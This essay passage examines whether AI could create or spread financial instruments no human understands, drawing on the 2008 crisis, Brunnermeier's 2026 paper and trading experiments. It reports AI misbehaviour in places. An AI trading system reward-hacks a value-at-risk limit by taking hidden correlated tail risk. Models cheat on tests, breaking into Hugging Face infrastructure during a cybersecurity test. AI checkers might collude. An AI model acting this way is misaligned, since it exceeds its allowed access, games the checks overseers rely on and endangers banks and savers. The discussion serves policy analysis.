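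Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a fuller warning in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that fund managers' pay tempted them to take hidden "tail" risks, which bring good returns in most years and very occasionally cause disaster. Managers earned much more when they beat their rivals and lost relatively little when they fell behind. His example was a manager who sells guarantees against default and seems skilled while collecting the premiums, until a borrower fails. Managers also copied one another, because they were less likely to be fired for losses that everyone else shared.

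Rajan said banks might not be able to help in a crisis, because they kept the most complicated part of the risks they sold and now relied on being able to trade to hedge it. He thought the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" had grown but was still small. He proposed that managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay invested in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

At the conference, a tribute to Greenspan, Federal Reserve governor Kohn replied politely but firmly. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) argued that investors could take more risk without making the system more fragile, because people who wanted the risk now held it. He also expected firms to restrain their managers to protect their own reputations. His best evidence was that lending had continued between 2001 and 2003, even though share prices fell steeply and defaults rose.

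Rajan had already questioned that evidence in his speech, where he said that a shock to credit might do more harm than a shock to shares, as it later did. He identified the risks of selling default guarantees, of herding and of depending on markets that might freeze. He did not predict when the crisis would come or that American mortgages would start it, and he said that new kinds of finance had made the world better off. He identified the risks by understanding how people were paid and what they would do when frightened, without examining a single CDO.

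Some buyers protected themselves with even less analysis. A writer in Prospect recalls asking a City of London veteran about the CDO craze and being told, "Didn't understand them, didn't buy any".

### From falling house prices to a panic

As mortgage defaults rose, the firms that held CDO tranches had to write down their value. Losses then fell on companies that had sold protection, such as the insurer AIG. It had sold credit default swaps on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, and no rule had required it to set aside capital for them. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the securities lost market value or if the rating agencies downgraded AIG itself, so it could run out of cash long before it owed a payout. Goldman Sachs made its first large demand for collateral, $1.8 billion, in July 2007. After a downgrade in September 2008, AIG could not meet the demands, and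 the Federal Reserve initially lent it $85 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers had not known the terms of these swaps, though they could have learned them by reading the contracts.

Meanwhile, lenders were withdrawing short-term money. Investment banks financed much of their business through repo, in which a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. In effect, this is a loan with the security as collateral. A lender who lends $98 million against securities worth $100 million has taken a 2% "haircut". If the lender asks for 10% the next morning, the bank must find $8 million at once or sell assets. When many banks sell together, prices fall, and lenders ask for larger haircuts.

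The Yale economist Gary Gorton argues that this was an old-fashioned bank run in a new place. Lenders knew that some mortgage securities were bad but could not tell which banks held them, so they pulled back from all of them. He compares this to a report of contaminated beef. Shoppers who don't know which packets are affected stop buying mince, and most of the meat that goes to waste is good. In this account, limited losses became a general panic because of opacity, meaning that outsiders could not work out what an instrument was worth or who would bear its losses.

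The loss figures support Harari up to a point. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets*, Danielsson notes that potential losses of less than $200 billion on subprime mortgages brought down the financial system, while the stock market can lose that much in a day with little effect. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed private mortgage securities until the end of 2013 and found that those with an AAA rating had lost only 2.3% on average. Lenders who refused to accept these AAA securities as collateral in 2008 were, on the whole, turning down something fairly safe.

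But Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams, who studied the CDOs built from such securities, put the write-downs at $420 billion, about 65% of the amount originally issued. The two results are compatible, because most of these CDOs held the riskier tranches of mortgage pools, and Ospina and Uhlig's figure covers the safest. So fear was excessive in the market for the safest tranches but fully justified in the market for CDOs. A bank that had kept many CDOs could be insolvent, and its lenders would have stopped lending to it sooner if they'd had perfect information.

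For this reason many accounts put more weight on debt. By one measure in the Inquiry Commission's report, the five big investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of capital. At the end of 2007 one of them, Bear Stearns, had $11.8 billion of its own money against $383.6 billion of liabilities, including as much as $70 billion in overnight loans. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. Hennessey and colleagues add that many firms failed at about the same time because they had all bet on housing, an explanation that doesn't depend on confusion about who held what.

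Opacity helps to explain why lenders also abandoned sound borrowers, but it could hardly have done so much damage without the debt. In Kohn's example of 2001 to 2003, investors lost far more on shares than anyone lost on subprime mortgages, yet the banks kept lending. Most of those investors had not bought their shares with overnight loans. If investors had borrowed little, losses on an incomprehensible instrument would make them poorer without bringing down the economy, so the fifth link in Harari's scenario depends on borrowing that he never mentions.

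Gorton does not think opacity is always a fault. With Tri Vi Dang and Bengt Holmström, he argues that safe debt works because nobody needs to examine it. Suppose a claim pays the first $80 million from a pool of loans that is almost certainly worth more than $90 million. Finding out whether the pool is worth $95 million or $105 million would cost money and would not change what the claim pays, so people trade the claim without asking questions, much as they accept a banknote. If bad news suggests that the pool may be worth only $80 million, the details of the loans start to matter. People become afraid to trade with anyone who has studied those details and may know more than they do, and the market stops.

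This is a good explanation of why investors could know so little for years without anything going wrong. It also makes Harari's second link seem much less ominous by itself, since ignorance is normal in a market for safe debt. But bad loans can build up when nobody checks them. The Inquiry Commission found that financial firms had traded mortgage securities without ever examining them, and in some cases knowing they were bad.

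### How soon anyone could explain it

For about a year, Washington looked rather like the end of Harari's scenario, with officials asking what was happening and getting poor answers. The Treasury did not understand how badly off Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were until August 2008, weeks before it took them over. A month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts would affect other firms.

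These officials mainly lacked records of who owed what to whom. The records were scattered among the firms, and someone with the authority to demand them could eventually put them together. General explanations of the crisis came sooner. In March 2008 the President's Working Group, the committee that had rejected Born's inquiry ten years earlier, blamed careless subprime lending, flawed credit ratings and poor risk management at large institutions. Gorton presented his account of the panic at Jackson Hole that August, before Lehman failed.

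By 2011 the Inquiry Commission could trace losses from individual lenders through CDOs to particular banks, and none of its members had trouble working out what a CDO was obliged to pay. They still disagreed about how much each cause mattered, and Hennessey and colleagues admitted that nobody knew whether investors had behaved irrationally during the credit bubble. Economists have similar arguments about the Great Depression.

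Investigators of the crash that Harari imagines could still seize the accounts, see which firms had lost money and find out how much those firms had borrowed, which might be enough to organise a rescue. But if no human could understand the contract itself, they could not say why it had failed or how much more it would lose, and a government would need to know both to decide whom to rescue.

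## Whether AI could create and spread instruments beyond human understanding

Arora and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that a person can already write a contract whose value no buyer can work out, but the seller in their model knows what it is worth. AI would add something new if it created contracts that nobody could value, including the banks that sold them. Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist and one of Arora's co-authors, has since examined how people might come to depend on machines whose decisions they cannot follow. He presented his paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026), in August 2026 at Jackson Hole, the conference where Rajan had given his warning 21 years earlier. The paper lists Harari's *Nexus* among its references. In his slides, Brunnermeier also quoted Harari's prediction, made in The Economist that month,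 that within a decade no human will understand the financial system.

Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse "tail" scenario, an unlikely but serious one that authorities should prepare for. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance, such as cheap personal advice and better fraud detection, will probably outweigh the risks. The reporter Ann Saphir described the paper as heavy on philosophy and mostly free of equations.

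### Asymmetric understanding

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. In the Abacus deal, if the SEC was right, Goldman Sachs could have given the other side the missing information in one sentence.

In what Brunnermeier calls "asymmetric understanding", one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads the first, even with the best available account of its behaviour. AI systems have learned from vast amounts of people's writing about themselves, but people cannot translate an AI's decision rule into concepts they know.

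He defines understanding relative to a question, such as how much a tranche will pay if house prices fall by a fifth. Somebody understands the matter if learning more about the underlying mechanism would not change the answer. Let a(M, i) be the answer that a picture of the world, M, gives in circumstances i. M counts as understanding if, for every correct and more detailed picture M′ and all the circumstances that the question covers,

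|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error that doesn't matter for the question.

Aspirin passes this test. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned what it did from experience and statistics. John Vane explained the mechanism in 1971, but this did not change how doctors prescribed it. Not knowing the mechanism for seven decades did no harm because aspirin's effects are stable and a drug cannot adapt to get around tests.

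The board game Go offers a contrasting example. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought its thirty-seventh move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped it win. AlphaGo had assessed the position correctly when the experts had not, but this difference disappeared once they worked out the logic of the move.

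These examples help make Harari's second link more precise. Investors can safely hold an instrument whose inner workings nobody knows, as long as its record remains a good guide. Fitch's fifty years of rising house prices stopped being a good guide. Brunnermeier puts Treasury bonds and broad index funds in the same class as aspirin, but excludes products built on AI trading because the AI keeps adapting. A fixed contract drafted by an AI would fall somewhere in between, because its terms could not change but an AI trading it could change how it trades.

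Move 37 also suggests that incomprehension may be temporary. Brunnermeier cites research showing that human Go players improved and became more inventive after AlphaGo's victory. But a financial instrument could do damage before anyone understood it. Brunnermeier imagines traders using AI to manoeuvre a central bank into having to rescue them, with officials recognising the trap only afterwards.

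### A dangerous product that nobody intended

An AI could also produce a harmful product without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank tells a trading system to earn the highest return it can while keeping value-at-risk below a limit. Value-at-risk is a standard measure of likely loss. At the 99% level, it is the loss that the bank should exceed only one time in a hundred. The measure ignores how large the loss is when that happens. Brunnermeier warns that the system may therefore find strategies that keep value-at-risk low while exposing the bank to rare, enormous losses. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

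Value-at-risk can miss very large losses. Suppose a contract has a 99.5% chance of earning $1 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $150 million. It makes about $245,000 on average, and its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss, because the loss is too rare to count. If the system sells 100 of these contracts and they fail independently, value-at-risk rises to about $350 million. If all 100 fail in the same event, value-at-risk again shows no loss, although the bank now has a one-in-200 chance of losing $15 billion. The average profit is the same in both cases, so a system with a tight value-at-risk limit would choose the contracts that fail together.

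Human traders can take this kind of risk too, as the manager in Rajan's 2005 speech did. But a trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution, as Brunnermeier points out, and an AI system has no such incentive to stay within it. In this example, an auditor could still find the problem by asking what would make all the contracts fail at once. Harari's scenario requires a product in which nobody can find that common cause.

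### How such an instrument could spread

Brunnermeier gives no example of an instrument that an AI has designed. If a bank had one, lawyers, buyers, rating agencies and regulators would still have to accept it before the instrument could threaten an economy.

Legal documentation is a fairly weak barrier. A contract needs terms that a court can enforce, but those terms can be simple even when the contract's value is hard to work out. The contract based on two secret prime numbers pays out if an unemployment figure matches a single digit, which any judge could check.

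Buyers' reluctance is a stronger barrier. Brunnermeier expects less sophisticated investors to withdraw from markets they cannot understand, or to move to trading venues that exclude AI. An instrument with openly baffling mathematics might therefore sell poorly, but one that promised a steady return and looked like ordinary safe debt could sell very well, as AAA tranches did. Buyers might also ask their own AI systems for advice and accept a recommendation they could not check.

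A rating would help to reassure buyers, but the rating agency would need a model of the instrument. If its analysts could not understand the instrument, they could refuse to rate it, or they could rely on the seller's model or another AI. A rating produced that way would not prove that anyone had understood the risk, as mortgage CDOs showed.

Capital and collateral rules can work even if nobody understands the instrument. A lender who distrusts a security can demand more collateral, and a regulator can make a bank fund more of it with the bank's own money. At Jackson Hole, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, Rajan listed capital, collateral and margins as the ways people in finance already deal with things they cannot explain. He added limits on scale and leverage for cases where one party is much more capable than the others. He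 also asked whether humans are easier to explain than AI, and whether the contest will be between humans and AI, since both sides will probably use AI.

Despite their disagreement, Brunnermeier's view here is fairly close to Rajan's. He wants regulators to replace finely tuned rules with simple, strict ones, because a capable AI can exploit each detail of a complicated rule. He admits that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, but they would still limit the borrowing that made the losses of 2008 so destructive. A capital requirement based on value-at-risk would work much less well, because the contracts that fail together would appear to need almost no capital.

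Brunnermeier worries most directly about product approval. Regulators review the prospectuses of public offerings and set rules on which complex products firms may sell to ordinary savers. People designed these procedures for products that humans invent. Checking a product still takes less work than inventing one by hand, but if AI makes invention almost effortless, reviewers may face far more products than they can examine. They could let the queue grow, which would protect buyers but delay useful products. Even strict review would miss many private contracts between large institutions, such as the swaps that AIG sold.

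Brunnermeier thinks drug approval is a poor model for regulating AI products. Unlike a drug, an AI adviser may change with each update after its trial. A drug also acts in a limited number of ways, but the range of things an AI system can do grows with its ability, so no fixed set of tests can cover it. AI systems can also cheat on tests. He cites an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test.

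These objections apply most strongly to products that keep acting after they are sold. A contract with fixed terms stays the same after a regulator approves it. But Brunnermeier points out that a complicated structured note, a security whose payments depend on how prices move over time, can also behave unpredictably in untested conditions.

### Whether supervisors could keep up

Brunnermeier would make approval provisional. Supervisors would try to break a product before its release, monitor it afterwards and withdraw it if necessary. He also proposes banning the public release of any AI model or AI-based financial product unless the supervisor already has a more capable model than the one that produced it.

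It is hard to see how supervisors would get a better AI model than the private sector has. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, write that the private sector spends several orders of magnitude more on AI than the authorities do. To stay ahead, supervisors would need governments to build their own leading models, or AI companies to give them each new model before selling the previous one. Even a better model would not ensure that any official understood its output.

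Still, AI could remove much of the ignorance that mattered before 2008. Reading a CDO's documents carefully was not worth the expense then, but software that reads contracts cheaply makes it more worthwhile. Brunnermeier agrees that a regulator with AI could read, monitor and stress-test on a scale no human examiner could match.

Researchers are already trying this on other kinds of data. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes SPOT, an indicator from a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper. SPOT uses AI to analyse millions of financial news reports and estimate the probability and severity of events that could trigger a crisis. Officials might use such an indicator to anticipate a shock, but they could not use it to estimate how much an obscure contract would lose in one.

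To do that, officials would need an explanation of the contract, and an AI's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Officials could test the explanation by changing the inputs and checking whether the results change as the explanation implies. They could also ask several AI systems to check the product. If five independent checkers each miss a given flaw one time in ten, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies of one model, all five may miss it one time in ten. Brunnermeier therefore wants checkers built on different models and trained on different data. He also worries that the checkers might learn to collude, and that a supervisor who cannot judge the product may be unable to judge the checkers either.

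Requiring a person to approve large transactions has a similar weakness. It resembles Suleyman's proposed limits on autonomy and would make somebody legally responsible. But that person would approve transactions blindly if they couldn't understand them or had too many to review.

### What trading experiments have found

In the most relevant experiments, AI systems trade simple assets that people have defined. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether trading algorithms would learn to limit competition without being told to. In their basic simulation, two algorithms are given an asset's true value and trade repeatedly in a market that also contains random orders, investors who respond only to the price, and a dealer who sets it. If the algorithms trade heavily on this information, the price moves against them and they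 earn less in total than if both traded less heavily.

The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple kind of trial-and-error learning. Each one keeps a table of how valuable every possible trade seems in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α controls how quickly old results lose their influence on the algorithm's estimates, and ρ, set at 0.95, controls how much weight the algorithm gives to future profits. The algorithm begins by making many random trades and gradually switches to those with the highest estimates. The two algorithms cannot communicate, and neither has any information that the other exists.

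The algorithms nevertheless learned to hold back, in two ways. When there was little random trading, a sharp price movement probably meant that somebody had traded aggressively. Both algorithms then traded aggressively for a while, which punished the deviation, before returning to caution. When there was a great deal of random trading, they couldn't read the price this way. Aggressive trades sometimes lost a lot through bad luck, so the algorithms estimated their value as low and stopped trying them, which meant the estimate was never corrected. If a trade did well through good luck, they kept using it until the results corrected the high estimate. The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

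Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper's abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent. That is a reasonable objection to the word, especially for the second mechanism, but it doesn't change the economic finding that the algorithms earned more than competition would allow and made prices less accurate.

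The experiment supports part of Harari's warning, since the algorithms found a profitable strategy that nobody had given them, but humans then worked out how it operated. Brunnermeier goes further than this evidence when he cites it for undetectable "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which traders push up a price and sell to latecomers, because the algorithms that Dou and colleagues describe hold back. These algorithms are also far simpler than current AI models, so the experiment cannot show whether people could explain a strategy that a current model found.

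A second set of experiments compared Q-learning with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) summarise results from their ECB working paper, *Ex Machina*. Several AI investors hold shares in a mutual fund, and each decides whether to cash them in. If the economy is very weak, the fund fails whatever they do. If the economy is strong enough, the fund survives even if they all cash in. In between, it survives only if enough of them keep their shares.

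The Q-learning investors all cashed in their shares even when the economy was strong enough that they had no reason to. During training, staying in the fund had sometimes left them with nothing, while leaving always brought a small, certain payment. Each bad experience made them less likely to stay and learn that staying could earn them more. Together they made themselves worse off, unlike the algorithms in the trading experiment, which had helped one another earn higher profits.

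The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. In the middle range their choices were unpredictable because, although the models were identical and had the same instructions, they made different predictions about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each model slightly different private information about the economy, their predictions became more similar and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

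This complicates the common fear that similar AI systems will all act alike. Rajan, who asked whether such correlated behaviour was the greatest danger, made the same point by having three chatbots rewrite "Mary had a little lamb". They produced three different versions, but this is weak evidence of how AI systems would behave in a market panic. The fund experiment raises more concern about Harari's fifth link than about his first two, because the Q-learning investors caused a run on an ordinary product.

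### The risks that officials put first

The Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, are more concerned about other dangers than about incomprehensible instruments. They worry that firms will use similar models and sell the same assets together, that many firms will depend on a few AI suppliers, that markets will move faster, and that criminals will use AI in cyberattacks. All of these could cause trouble even if firms traded only existing kinds of shares, bonds and loans.

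Brunnermeier shares the concern about suppliers. He wants central banks to test what would happen if a widely used model failed or its maker suddenly withdrew it, and whether banks could switch to another. In his slides, he cites the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's AI model Mythos as an example of dependence on a supplier.

Danielsson and Uthemann explain how such problems could become a crisis. They expect AI to amplify the three old causes of crises rather than create new ones: heavy borrowing, the rush for safety when firms fear they will fail, and opacity that makes firms distrust one another. They suggest that a financial institution pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. On an ordinary day, an AI might buy when prices fall, which would steady the market. If it concludes that its firm could fail, it will try to sell before everyone else,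 and other firms' systems will have the same reason to sell quickly. Markets could therefore be calmer most of the time but have more violent crises.

AI may also be least reliable when this decision matters most. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis only about once every 43 years, and each crisis differs in its details, so the training data contain few useful examples. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. Supervisors could then describe a shock, query each firm's system for its likely reaction, combine the answers and query the systems again. They concede that firms would find ways to game this as well.

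Opacity matters in this account, as it does in Harari's, but the instruments need not be new or especially complicated. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours. In 2008 officials had months to find out who owed what to whom, and still struggled. With only an afternoon, they might be unable to tell a president what was happening even if they could understand every contract involved.
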